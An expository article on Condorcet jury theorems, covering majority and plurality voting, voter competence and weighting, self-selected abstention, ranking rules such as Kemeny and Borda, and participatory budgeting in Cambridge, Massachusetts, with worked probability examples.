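# Jury theorems: how groups with noisy information pick the best option, and what changes when they must spend a budget

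## The problem: a hidden best option and many weak signals

Jury theorems are results in probability theory about groups voting on a question that has a right answer, which no member knows for certain. They relate the group's chance of deciding correctly to its size, the reliability of its members and the rule for counting their votes. The oldest goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher who published a treatise on probability and voting in 1785. Political theorists have since used such theorems to argue that democracies tend to choose well, and economists and computer scientists use them to study how voting combines information spread across many people.

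Suppose the residents of a town must choose between a roundabout and traffic lights for a dangerous junction. They all want the design that will lead to fewer injuries over the next ten years. One design is better by that measure, but nobody can observe which yet. Residents have only partial evidence. One drives through a similar roundabout every day, another has read some accident figures, and a third has watched children trying to cross. A voter's private, imperfect evidence about which option is best is called a *signal*. The residents then vote, and under *majority rule* the design with more than half of the votes wins.

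A voter's *competence*, p, measures the quality of their signal as the probability that their judgement is correct. A resident with p = 0.6 would pick the safer design in six out of ten such questions, which is only slightly better than tossing a coin.

Voters' judgements are *independent* if, once the stated facts are held fixed, whether one voter is right doesn't change how likely another is to be right. Here, the fixed fact is which design is safer. Before anyone knows that, a neighbour's preference for the roundabout is some evidence about how a stranger across town will vote, since both are responding to the same truth. But given that the roundabout is safer, their judgements are independent if the stranger is equally likely to be right whether or not the neighbour is. Residents who all read the same misleading newspaper article violate this condition.

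The last part of the model is the assumption of *informative voting*, which means that every voter reports exactly what their signal indicates. A resident whose evidence points to the traffic lights votes for the traffic lights. This has to be assumed even when everybody wants the same thing, because a voter who cares only about the right outcome can sometimes have reason to vote against their signal.

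### Condorcet's theorem

In its modern form the theorem runs as follows. An odd number n of voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter is correct with the same probability p, greater than one half, and independently of the others. The group decides by majority rule. Then the probability that the majority is correct increases as n grows, and it tends to 1 as n tends to infinity. (The odd number is there only to rule out ties.)

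For any particular group the probability comes from adding up the ways in which more than half the voters can be right:

P(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. With three voters and p = 0.6, either all three are right, with probability 0.216, or exactly two are, with probability 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, a modest gain on 0.6. The table gives the same calculation for larger groups and for two other levels of competence.

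| Number of voters | p = 0.51 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.510 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.515 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 11 | 0.527 | 0.753 | 0.247 |
| 101 | 0.580 | 0.979 | 0.021 |
| 1,001 | 0.737 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 |
| 10,001 | 0.977 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 |

Groups gain accuracy because their members' mistakes partly cancel out, but how fast accuracy rises with group size depends on p. A group of 101 voters with p = 0.6 is right about 98% of the time, while voters with p = 0.51 need a group of about 10,000 to do as well. A town meeting of voters with p = 0.51 is hardly more accurate than one of them alone.

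In each row, the middle and right-hand entries add up to 100 percent, because a voter who is right 40 percent of the time is wrong 60 percent of the time. Adding voters amplifies whatever tendency they have, so if they are usually wrong, a large electorate is almost sure to choose the worse option.

The theorem has two conclusions. The first is that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones, and the second is that reliability tends to 1 as the group grows, so that a huge group is practically infallible. The first can hold without the second, for example if reliability climbed from 0.6 towards a ceiling of 0.85. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) defends the first as a sensible reading of the wisdom of crowds and rejects the second as untenable for real electorates, largely because voters share evidence that is sometimes misleading. On this view, theorems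 that end in infallibility may amount to "arguments against their own premises". That seems the right way to read the bottom row of the table. It is not credible that ten thousand residents with p = 0.6 are wrong less than once in a thousand votes. If the arithmetic gives that result, the assumption that their errors were independent is probably false.

### What makes an answer correct

Jury theorems apply only if one option is correct for some reason other than having won the vote. If "the better design" just meant the design that most residents choose, the majority would be right by definition and there would be nothing for a theorem to prove. In the junction case, the standard is the number of injuries, which does not depend on how anybody voted.

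Condorcet considered two kinds of decision, trials and elections. *Mathematical Treasures*, by Swetz and Barnett, explains that he considered a verdict correct if it convicted the guilty or acquitted the innocent. In an election, the correct choice was the candidate or law that would best serve the common good. He assumed that voters gave their honest judgment of which option that was, not merely their personal preferences.

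The claim about elections has had many more critics than the claim about trials. Duncan Black, the economist who revived interest in Condorcet's voting theory in 1958, dismissed the idea of an independent standard of correctness in elections. The doubt has persisted, and Estlund's *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* lists it among the serious reasons why many accounts of democracy avoid appealing to correct outcomes. The objection is that if one resident wants lower taxes and another wants better libraries, neither is mistaken, and a vote settles their conflict without discovering anything. Schwartzberg's *Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges* (2015) sketches a defence of democracy that rests on respect for each citizen's judgement and needs no independent measure of whether the outcome was correct.

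One answer is that many collective decisions are not like the quarrel over libraries. Young (1994) argues in *Optimal Group Decisions* that Condorcet's reasoning applies wherever people agree about the objective and disagree about the means. The members of a central bank's board may all want the highest long-run growth but differ over whether to raise interest rates. Company directors may all want profits but back different candidates for chief executive. In both cases, they disagree about what will happen, and some of them are wrong.

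More generally, the theorems require only that whatever makes an option correct does not depend on who is in the group, how they deliberate or how they count the votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a process-independent standard. Facts of logic or observation can provide one, and so can moral facts, if there are any. Values that a society constructs for itself also qualify, provided that it settled on them before the vote. Often the problem is instead that nobody has specified the question. A presidential election might be meant to identify the candidate who would best promote the public good or the one who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences, and these may be different candidates.

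This reply refutes the claim that jury theorems can never apply to politics, but it doesn't supply a standard of correctness for any particular case. Anyone who applies a theorem to a vote on library funding still has to state what would make one side right and give some reason to think voters were judging only that question.

A recent objection is that, even granting the standard, it is unclear how anyone could check decisions against it. *Does this democracy work?* (Williams 2025) compares democratic theorists to early chemists, who needed an accurate thermometer to measure the temperature of water but needed to know that temperature to check the thermometer. Similarly, knowing that a disputed decision was just requires knowing that the electorate was reliable, which in turn requires a record of decisions already known to be just. This matters because, as the table shows, a majority of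 10,001 voters is correct 97.7 percent of the time when p = 0.51 but only 2.3 percent of the time when p = 0.49, and no one can tell by looking at an electorate which value applies. The objection leaves the mathematics of the theorem intact but weakens confidence that its premises hold, least of all where results eventually become known, as with injuries at a junction.

### From one decision to a budget

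Towns usually have several things to decide and limited money. In *participatory budgeting*, residents vote directly on how to spend part of a public budget. It began in Brazil in 1989, and more than 7,500 cities now use it, according to the City of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which has run its own programme since 2014. In recent years Cambridge has usually provided about one million dollars a year, with about 20 projects on the ballot. Cambridge Day, a local news outlet, reports that the amount reached two million dollars in one cycle and that the city has cut it to $500,000 for the March 2027 vote, with plans to restore it gradually.

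*Truth-Revealing Participatory Budgeting* (Han, Ivaniuk and colleagues, 2026) applies Condorcet's question to its motivating example, Cambridge. Voters see a short description of each project's goals and expected benefits, but no detailed plan, and they cannot know whether the project will work. Some winning projects elsewhere have turned out to be unsafe or to cost far more than expected. The paper defines a project's hidden *quality* as the true value it will prove to have, and treats the impressions residents get from campaigns, experts and neighbours as signals of that quality. In Cambridge, volunteers and city staff remove some of the uncertainty before the vote by assessing every proposal for need, impact, feasibility and cost. In the cycle that ended in March 2026, nearly 80 volunteers narrowed more than 1,100 ideas to 20 (City of Cambridge, 2026).

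The dispute about correctness also arises when groups spend a budget. Whether a rain garden will drain the street is a question of fact, but whether a dog park is worth more than rat control is much less clearly one, and a dog owner who votes for the park may not be judging the city's welfare at all. Han and colleagues set aside such conflicts of interest by assuming that every resident gets the same benefit from a given set of projects.

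Even on that assumption, the budget problem differs from the junction problem in three ways. The City of Cambridge's *PB Cycle 12* gives the March 2026 results in full, and they show all three differences.

The 10,172 voters chose nine of the 20 projects, so they had to find the best set, and 20 projects can form more than a million different sets. Theoretical work usually uses an *approval ballot*, on which a voter marks any number of options as acceptable. Cambridge's ballot is more restricted, with a limit of five projects for the 2027 vote, so a voter may leave a project unmarked without having a bad impression of it. A project can also win without votes from half the voters. The most popular one, to repair sidewalks around trees, had 5,057 votes, slightly under half of those voting. A project's success depends on how its *approval rate*, the probability that a randomly drawn voter approves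 it, compares with the rates of its rivals.

Projects on the ballot ranged in cost from $5,000 to $275,000, a *cost ratio* of 55. Cambridge funds projects in order of votes until the money runs out. The eight most popular cost $782,000 in total, which left $218,000 of the $1 million budget. The ninth, an upgrade of basketball courts, cost $250,000, and the city found extra money to fund it. If the city had kept to $1 million and skipped projects that did not fit, it would have funded four others further down the list for a total of $215,000: free bicycles for low-income residents, winter recreation hours, equipment for swimming pools and tools for loan. Each had fewer votes than the basketball courts, and two had fewer than half as many. Unlike a choice between two options with no stated price, this choice requires weighing votes against what else the same money would buy.

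The goal also changes, from being right to maximising welfare. A town that picks the wrong design for its junction has made a mistake, but a city that funds eight excellent projects and one poor one has still done rather well, so a useful measure must give credit for partial success. Han and colleagues score a set of projects by its total value and compare it with the best set the city could have afforded. They measure value in two ways. One adds up the qualities of the funded projects, whatever their size. The other multiplies each quality by the project's cost before adding, on the view that a larger project of the same quality does more good. The two measures can rank the same projects differently. If the basketball courts and the four smaller projects were all of equal quality, the four together would be worth four times as much as the courts by the first measure, but the courts would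 be worth more by the second, 250 to 215.

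## Why a majority of independent voters converges on the better of two options

The results about budgets build on the choice between two options, where both of Condorcet's conclusions have short proofs. One conclusion, that the accuracy of a majority tends to 1 as the group grows, follows almost immediately from the law of large numbers, which mathematicians already knew in 1785. For that reason, Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, credits Condorcet with the other conclusion, that a larger group is always more accurate than a smaller one.

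### Adding two voters

Suppose 2k + 1 residents, each correct with probability p, have voted on two designs for the junction, and two more equally competent residents then vote. The new votes can change the outcome only if the designs were one vote apart.

One possibility is that just k of the first group were right, so that the majority was wrong by one vote. The newcomers rescue the decision if both are right, and the probability of all this is C(2k + 1, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(k + 1) · p². The other possibility is that k + 1 were right and both newcomers are wrong, which spoils a correct decision. That has probability C(2k + 1, k + 1) · p^(k + 1) · (1 − p)^k · (1 − p)². The two counting terms are equal, because choosing which k voters are right also settles which k + 1 are wrong. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives the change in accuracy:

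P(2k + 3, p) − P(2k + 1, p) = C(2k + 1, k) · (p(1 − p))^(k + 1) · (2p − 1).

Only the last factor can be negative, so each new pair of voters raises accuracy if p is above one half and lowers it if p is below one half.

Starting from one voter with p = 0.6, k is 0 and the formula gives a gain of 1 × 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048. Adding two voters therefore raises accuracy from 0.600 to 0.648, which matches the direct count for three voters. The next pair adds 0.035, raising accuracy to 0.683. Each pair helps less than the one before, because raising k by one multiplies the gain by less than 4p(1 − p), which never exceeds 1.

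### How many voters are enough

By the law of large numbers, the share of voters who are right settles down to p as the group grows. If p is above one half, the chance that this share falls below one half must shrink to nothing. The law doesn't give a rate, however, and a town needs to know whether a hundred voters will do or a hundred thousand. Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average of independent quantities strays from its expected value, supplies one:

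probability of error ≤ exp(−2n(p − ½)²).

For votes the proof takes only a few lines. Let M be the number of voters who are right minus the number who are wrong, so that the group errs when M is zero or negative. Let r = √((1 − p)/p), which is less than 1. Then r^M is at least 1 whenever the group errs, and it is positive otherwise, so the probability of error cannot exceed the expected value of r^M. Because the voters are independent, that expected value is a product of n identical factors, one for each voter. Each factor is p · r + (1 − p)/r, which simplifies to 2√(p(1 − p)). Hence

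probability of error ≤ (4p(1 − p))^(n/2).

Since 4p(1 − p) equals 1 − 4(p − ½)², and 1 − x is never more than exp(−x), Hoeffding's bound follows.

For 99% accuracy, the exponent must reach about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. The table compares the group size that the bound guarantees is sufficient with the size actually needed, which a normal approximation estimates closely.

| Competence | Enough according to the bound | Actually enough |
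|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6 | 231 voters | about 130 |
| p = 0.51 | 23,027 voters | about 13,500 |

Voters with p = 0.51 have a tenth of the advantage over a coin toss that voters with p = 0.6 have, so a group needs a hundred times as many of them to be equally reliable. The bound overstates the number of voters needed by a factor of nearly two, but it holds almost unchanged when voters differ in competence.

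### What the count reveals

All these probabilities describe the group before anyone has counted the votes. Once the count is known, it is possible to say more. Suppose that the two designs were equally likely to be the safer one beforehand, and that a residents voted for the roundabout and b for the traffic lights, with a larger than b. If the roundabout is safer, the probability of exactly those votes is p^a · (1 − p)^b. If the lights are safer, it is (1 − p)^a · p^b. Dividing the first by the second leaves (p/(1 − p))^(a − b), so with a margin of d = a − b votes,

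probability that the majority is right = 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d).

For a given p, the probability that the majority is right depends only on the margin in votes, not on the size of the group or the winning share. With p = 0.6, that probability is 0.983 for both a 10 to 0 vote and a 505 to 495 vote. Votes of 6 to 4 and 60 to 40 have the same winning share, but the probability is 0.69 for the first and above 0.999 for the second. Opposing votes cancel because a pair with one vote for each design is equally probable whichever design is safer, so only the unpaired votes are evidence.

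This holds if p is known. A vote of 505 to 495 would be a reason to doubt that p is 0.6, because a thousand voters with that p would normally split about 600 to 400. The vote share then matters as evidence of the voters' competence. But we can't tell from the share whether p is above or below one half, since groups with p = 0.4 split in the same proportions as groups with p = 0.6.

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) applies the formula to a person who asks several AI models the same yes-or-no question, such as whether a medical scan shows signs of cancer. With 14 independent advisers, each right with probability 0.7, and a coin toss to settle any tie, the majority is right with probability 0.938 before the answers are known. If the advisers then split 8 to 6, that probability drops to 0.845, so a user is right to trust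 the answer less after a narrow vote.

Their main result is that as a panel grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right, but the panel also becomes almost certain to be divided, meaning that at least two advisers are on each side. If twenty advisers are each right with probability p = 0.9, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, and the user sees a divided panel about 61% of the time.

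When p, each adviser's chance of being right, is below 0.8, a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority as the panel grows. In large panels of n advisers, the chance of near-unanimity shrinks roughly like p^n, while the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (4p(1 − p))^(n/2). The two rates are equal at p = 0.8, and below that near-unanimity disappears faster. A split first becomes more likely than a correct majority with 6 advisers for p = 0.6, 14 for p = 0.7 and 32 for p = 0.75.

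The comparison is a little odd because a panel can be both divided and right, as a panel of 14 advisers with p = 0.7 is about 89% of the time. The crossing point is less useful in practice than the simpler fact that competent, independent voters will usually disagree visibly, so disagreement alone is no sign that the vote has failed. Sasahara and colleagues hypothesize that users would lose confidence in a divided panel, but leave this for experiments to test.

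### Voters of unequal competence

Real voters are not equally well informed, but the limit still holds if they are competent enough on average. In the proof of Hoeffding's bound, each voter contributes one factor to a product, and these factors differ when voters differ. A product of positive numbers is never larger than it would be if every number were replaced by their average. The bound therefore still holds with average competence in place of p, and accuracy tends to 1 as long as that average stays above one half by some fixed amount. *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) proves this result and identifies which distributions of competence make a group most and least accurate.

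Many voters can then do no better than chance, or even worse, without spoiling the outcome. Suppose that nine voters in ten toss a coin and the tenth is right 70% of the time. Average competence is 0.52, and the bound guarantees 99% accuracy with 5,757 voters. The coin-tossers' votes mostly cancel out, so the informed minority usually decides the outcome.

The words "by some fixed amount" are essential, because a large majority can do little better than a coin even when every voter is better than one. Suppose the best-informed residents vote first and the i-th has competence ½ + 0.4/i. The first is right with probability 0.9, the second with 0.7 and the hundredth with 0.504. The group's total advantage grows only like the logarithm of its size, while the random variation in the count grows like the square root. A majority of 10,001 such voters is right about 53% of the time, and this falls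 toward 50% as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Paroush (1998) with a condition that rules this out, namely that everyone's competence stays above one half by the same fixed margin.

The claim that reliability grows with group size fails more easily than the claim about the limit, because adding even two reasonably good voters can lower accuracy. A single voter with p = 0.9 is right 90% of the time. If two voters with p = 0.6 join and the group decides by majority, accuracy falls to 79%, because the two newcomers can outvote the first voter.

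The earlier calculation shows when this happens. If every member of the existing group has competence p and both newcomers have competence q, the newcomers raise accuracy exactly when

(q/(1 − q))² > p/(1 − p).

A group can gain from newcomers who are weaker than its existing members. Newcomers to a group with p = 0.9 help only if q is above 0.75, whereas newcomers to a group with p = 0.6 help if q is above about 0.55. These thresholds do not depend on the size of the existing group.

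How much this weakens the case for large electorates depends on what the majority is compared with. For jurors who are all better than chance, *A nonasymptotic Condorcet jury theorem* (2000) gives a condition under which the majority does better than a juror drawn at random from the group. The same inequality then holds for an odd-sized subgroup chosen at random. Beating a random member is a much lower standard than beating the best one, but it is the relevant standard if nobody knows who the best member is.

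### The best weights

Equal votes waste information when some voters are known to be more accurate than others. Grofman, Owen and Feld's *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* treats a group's accuracy as a function of its members' competence, its size and its decision procedure. The procedure is often the easiest of these to change.

The best procedure follows from the same reasoning as the margin formula. Start again from equal odds. Each vote for the roundabout multiplies the odds that the roundabout is safer by p_i/(1 − p_i), where p_i is that voter's competence, and each vote for the lights divides the odds by the corresponding figure. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Give voter i the weight

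w_i = log(p_i/(1 − p_i)),

and the roundabout is more likely to be the safer design exactly when its supporters have more total weight than its opponents. A rule that always chooses the heavier side thus picks the likelier option for every possible pattern of votes, and no other rule can have a smaller chance of error. Nitzan and Paroush published this result in 1982, and Shapley and Grofman derived it as well.

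A voter with p = 0.6 has a weight of 0.41, and one with p = 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, enough to outweigh five voters with p = 0.6 but not six. A voter who tosses a coin has a weight of zero. A voter who is usually wrong, with p below one half, has a negative weight, so their vote for the roundabout is evidence for the lights.

*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem or the Miracle of Aggregation* (2021) illustrates weighted voting with five people. Two have a weight of 1/3 each, and the other three have a weight of 1/9 each. Suppose the first two are right with probability 0.9 and the other three with probability 0.6.

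| Rule | Probability of a correct decision |
|---|---|
| One member picked at random decides | 0.720 |
| Simple majority | 0.877 |
| One of the two experts decides | 0.900 |
| Weighted majority | 0.927 |

Under the weighted rule, the two experts win when they agree, even if the other three all vote against them. When the experts disagree, their votes cancel and the other three decide by majority. A simple majority does worse than one expert because the three mediocre voters can overrule both experts. The weighted rule prevents this, and it does better than one expert because the mediocre voters affect the result only when the experts disagree.

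The example gives each expert's vote 3 times the weight of an ordinary vote. The optimal ratio, given by the logarithmic formula, is 5.4. Both ratios lead to the same decisions, as would any ratio above 1.5, because two experts would still outweigh three other voters. Rough estimates of competence can therefore be good enough in small groups.

In *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, Berend and Kontorovich (2013) showed that the accuracy of the optimal rule in large groups is determined by Φ, the sum over all voters of the weight w_i times the voter's advantage over a coin toss, p_i − ½. The probability of error is at most exp(−Φ/2). They also proved a lower bound on the error that depends only on Φ, so the error approaches zero if and only if Φ grows without bound.

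This explains what went wrong when competence drifted towards one half. With competences of ½ + 0.4/i, Φ stays finite however many voters join, so the group doesn't have enough information for any rule to reach certainty. If competence falls more slowly, say as ½ + 0.3/√i, the group has enough information, but weighting votes equally wastes it. The accuracy of a simple majority levels off at about 88%, while that of the weighted majority tends to 1, although very slowly.

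Voters' competences are hard to determine. Berend and Kontorovich consider voters who have each answered earlier questions whose correct answers are now known. No rule based on such records is best for every possible set of true competences. If the records are long, putting the observed success rates into the logarithmic formula works nearly as well as using the true competences. If they are short, the formula is risky because it gives infinite weight to anyone who has answered three questions out of three correctly. It is safer to weight each voter by the observed success rate minus one half, but this rule can't take full advantage of a single outstanding expert.

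A town has no such record for its residents, and people can dispute the obvious substitutes, such as education. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Estlund uses this point against rule by the competent few. He grants that some citizens judge better than others, but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those excluded could rightly object. The mathematics of weighting doesn't answer that objection, because it assumes the competences are known.

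### Letting unsure voters abstain

Another approach is to leave the weighting to the voters themselves. Someone who has reason to think that their judgement is no better than a coin toss can stay out of the vote, and the group gets some of the benefit of weighting without any official having to grade its members. (Abstaining because voting takes time and effort raises different questions, which belong with the incentives to report honestly.)

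Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, proves a jury theorem for voters who learn how competent they are. There are N voters and T rounds, each with a new two-option question. In the first T − 1 rounds, everyone answers privately and then finds out whether they were right. These rounds let each voter form a belief about their own competence, p_i, but don't improve it. For instance, a voter who starts out treating every value of p_i between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, then gets three answers right and two wrong, is about two-thirds confident that their p_i is above 1/2. In the last round, only those whose confidence exceeds a threshold vote, and a simple majority of them decides.

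This result assumes that each voter's competence is fixed, that the practice questions are of the same kind as the final one, that everyone gets accurate feedback on every answer, and that signals are independent across voters and rounds. Residents who vote once on a junction and learn the outcome ten years later meet almost none of these conditions. Karge has in mind groups of language models that are allowed to decline a question, for which practice and feedback are easier to arrange.

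Let q_i be the probability that voter i passes the threshold and votes. The expected margin for the correct option is then S = Σ (2p_i − 1) · q_i, summed over all voters. If S is positive, the group is right with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−S² / (2 · Σ ((T − 1)(2p_i − 1)² + 4))).

Karge also simulated the process, using a population in which half the voters have p = 0.75 and half have p = 0.35. Of the 20 rounds, 19 were for practice. With a confidence threshold of one half, a voter takes part after getting at least ten practice questions right. The better voters do this 99% of the time and the worse ones only 9% of the time, which raises the average competence of those voting from 0.55 to about 0.72. For 50 voters, a normal approximation puts the group's accuracy at roughly 99%, compared with 73% if everybody votes. The simulations show the same advantage, but accuracy drops if the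 threshold is very high, because even the better voters rarely reach it.

For those 50 voters, however, Karge's formula guarantees only 17% accuracy. Part of the gap comes from the method of proof, which counts every practice round as another source of variation in the result, so longer practice can weaken the guarantee even as it makes the vote more accurate. This seems avoidable, because each voter's decision to take part depends only on that voter's own record. The final votes are therefore independent, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to them directly. It guarantees an accuracy of at least 1 − exp(−S²/(2N)), which is about 75% in the same case.

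Karge's theorem about the limit has a different kind of gap. Under the theorem, accuracy tends to 1 if average competence stays above one half by a fixed amount and every voter with p of at least one half has some minimum chance of voting. Voters may have different thresholds. But suppose the voters with p = 0.75 are so cautious that they vote a tenth of the time, while those with p = 0.35 always vote. Both conditions hold, but the expected margin is negative, so a large group would almost surely choose the worse option. The proof works if all voters start from the same belief and apply the same threshold, because better voters are then always more likely to vote than worse ones. Abstention improves the vote only when more competent voters are also more confident, so a group whose least reliable members are its most confident would decide better if everybody voted.

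## Choosing the best of several options

Suppose the council adds a third design for the junction, a raised crossing. A resident who guesses now has a one in three chance of picking the safest design, so one who picks it 40 percent of the time has useful evidence. Condorcet's theorem doesn't cover such voters, because it requires competence above one half. Under *plurality rule*, each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins, even without a majority. A large group can then do well with voters much less competent than Condorcet's theorem requires.

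### The plurality theorem

List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended Condorcet's theorem to plurality voting. Exactly one of m options is correct, and each voter independently chooses the first option with probability p_1, the second with probability p_2, and so on. Voters need only be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. The correct option is then more likely than any other to win, and its probability of winning tends to 1 as the group grows.

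Suppose each resident votes for the safest design with probability 0.40 and for the other two designs with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25. List and Goodin calculated how often the correct option wins, counting ties as failures.

| Number of voters | Probability that the correct option wins |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.410 |
| 51 | 0.605 |
| 101 | 0.692 |
| 301 | 0.834 |
| 601 | 0.918 |
| 1,001 | 0.965 |

With 11 voters the safest design is the likeliest winner, yet it usually fails to win. Reaching 99% takes about 1,600 voters.

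The first half of the theorem follows from swapping totals. Take any result in which a wrong option j wins, and exchange its total with that of the correct option c. If the two totals differ by d votes, the new result is more probable than the old one by a factor of (p_c/p_j)^d. Every way for j to win therefore has a likelier counterpart in which c wins. The second half follows from the law of large numbers, and the method that gave the error bound for two options also gives a rate here:

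probability that j gets at least as many votes as c ≤ (1 − (√p_c − √p_j)²)^n.

Among the wrong options, the strongest has the most effect on the outcome. In the example, the design with probability 0.25 has almost no effect on the outcome once there are a few hundred voters.

A group's performance therefore depends on how its members' errors are distributed as well as on how often they are right. With 51 voters who are each right 51 percent of the time, the correct option wins with probability 0.557 against a single rival, but with probability 0.972 if the errors split almost evenly between two rivals. If voters choose the correct design only 40 percent of the time and one wrong design attracts 45 percent, perhaps because it looks safer than it is, a large group will almost surely choose wrongly. Anyone who applies the theorem has to defend a claim about how errors are distributed among the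 wrong options, which is harder than defending the claim that voters do better than a random guess.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states only as a conjecture that reliability rises steadily with group size, and whether it holds depends on how ties are treated. In the example, one voter is right with probability 0.40. With three voters, the correct option wins outright with probability only 0.352, because they split three ways 21 percent of the time. If a random draw settles such ties, the probability rises to 0.422.

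A similar theorem, which Karge credits to Everaere and colleagues (2010), holds for approval ballots. It requires the correct option to have a higher approval rate than each wrong option. The rates can be high or low, so 0.70 against 0.65 is enough, and so is 0.30 against 0.25. Voters must be independent of one another, but the marks on a single ballot need not be. The theorem still applies if, for example, a resident approves every design that slows traffic.

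If the correct option's approval rate exceeds every other by at least g, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of error to (m − 1) · exp(−ng²/2). For a gap of 0.05 and 99% accuracy, 3,685 voters are enough with two options and 6,040 with twenty. Adding options costs little as long as the gap stays the same. (Filling several places by approval votes raises further questions, which belong with the budget problem.)

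### What rankings add

A resident who names only a favourite doesn't show how they rank the other designs. Several rules use full rankings instead. The *Borda count* gives an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below it. The *single transferable vote* repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and passes its votes to the next choice on each ballot. The *Coombs rule* eliminates the option with the most last places. *Pairwise majority rule* picks the option that beats each of the others in a two-way comparison.

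List and Goodin compared these rules using artificial rankings. Each voter draws a first choice according to set probabilities, then a second choice from the remaining options in proportion to their probabilities. For 51 voters and probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, they found the following.

| Rule | Probability that the correct option wins |
|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.666 |
| Single transferable vote | 0.737 |
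| Pairwise majority | 0.740 |
| Borda count | 0.760 |
| Coombs | 0.775 |

List and Goodin conclude that accuracy gives little reason to prefer one rule to another. That is fair for large electorates, where all the rules do well, but a gap of eleven percentage points would matter to a committee of 51. The size of the gap also depends on how they generated the rankings, which gave voters real information about second and third places. If voters knew only their favourite and ordered the rest at random, ranking the rest would add no information.

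Pairwise majority rule has a problem of its own, which Condorcet illustrated with 60 voters and three options.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 23 | A, B, C |
| 17 | B, C, A |
| 10 | C, A, B |
| 8 | C, B, A |
| 2 | B, A, C |

The first and third groups prefer A to B, so A beats B by 33 to 27. Of the 60 voters, 42 prefer B to C, and 35 prefer C to A. The majorities form a *cycle*, in which every option loses to another. Young suggests thinking of the options as ways to cut crime: hiring police, lengthening prison sentences and training former convicts. If one policy reduces crime most per dollar and another comes second, at least one of the three majorities must be wrong.

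List and Goodin show that the risk of a cycle approaches zero as voters are added, provided each voter is at least slightly more likely to favor the correct option than any other. On these assumptions, cycles arise by chance, mostly in small groups, and the problem is to decide which of the conflicting majorities to reject.

### The likeliest ranking

*Maximum likelihood estimation* is a general method for such problems. For each possible answer, one calculates how probable the observed votes would be if that answer were true, then picks the answer that makes them most probable. If all answers were equally probable beforehand, this is also the most probable answer given the votes.

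The calculation requires a *noise model*, which specifies how probable each vote is under each possible truth. In Condorcet's model, each voter judges every pair of options and gets each pair right with probability p, which is greater than one half. All these judgements are independent. The 60 voters make 180 judgements, three each. If the true ranking is A, B, C, the number of correct judgements is 33 + 42 + 25 = 100, and the probability of the votes is proportional to p^100 · (1 − p)^80. The same method gives the probability of the votes under each of the other rankings.

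| Supposed true ranking | Judgements that agree with it |
|---|---|
| B, C, A | 104 |
| A, B, C | 100 |
| B, A, C | 94 |
| C, A, B | 86 |
| C, B, A | 80 |
| A, C, B | 76 |

Whatever the exact value of p, the votes are more probable under a ranking that agrees with more of the judgements, so B, C, A is the most likely ranking. With p = 0.6, the votes are about five times as probable under B, C, A as under A, B, C. Plurality rule would have chosen A, which has 23 first places against 19 for B and 18 for C.

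In this model, a voter who judges three pairs independently may end up with a personal cycle, which happens 24 percent of the time when p = 0.6. The usual remedy is to discard such a set of judgements and draw again. This doesn't change which ranking is most likely, because personal cycles are equally common whichever ranking is true. Statisticians call the model with this change *Mallows' model*.

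Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, credits Condorcet with a statistically correct method for finding the most likely ranking. The method is now called the *Kemeny rule*, and it selects the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the voters, counted over all pairs of options and all ballots. John Kemeny proposed it in 1959 as a compromise between opinions, without assuming that any ranking was true. Condorcet solved the case of three options. If the majorities form a cycle, his solution ignores the narrowest, here A's victory over B, and follows the other two. According to Young, Condorcet became confused when there were more than three options and did not reach the right answer.

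The rule is hard to apply to a long ballot. Six options have 720 possible rankings, which a computer can check instantly, but the 20 projects on a Cambridge ballot have more than two billion billion. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* notes that finding even the top option of a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

### The option likeliest to be best

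A town that will build only one design doesn't need a full ranking. The design most likely to be best may not be the one that comes first in the most likely ranking. A design's chance of being best is the sum of the probabilities of all the rankings in which it comes first, and several fairly likely rankings can together be more probable than the single most likely one.

An example that Condorcet used against Borda shows how this happens. Among 81 voters, Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, while Paul beats Jack by 69 to 12. The most likely ranking is Peter, Paul, Jack, which agrees with 170 of the voters' pairwise judgements. Swapping Peter and Paul gives a ranking that agrees with 169. Suppose that p is only 0.51 and that all six rankings were equally probable beforehand.

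| True ranking | Probability given the votes |
|---|---|
| Peter, Paul, Jack | 43.3% |
| Paul, Peter, Jack | 41.6% |
| Paul, Jack, Peter | 8.7% |
| Peter, Jack, Paul | 4.4% |
| Jack first, either order | 1.8% |

Paul has a 50.4 percent probability of being the best candidate, and Peter has 47.8 percent. Paul also wins under the Borda count, with 109 points to Peter's 101.

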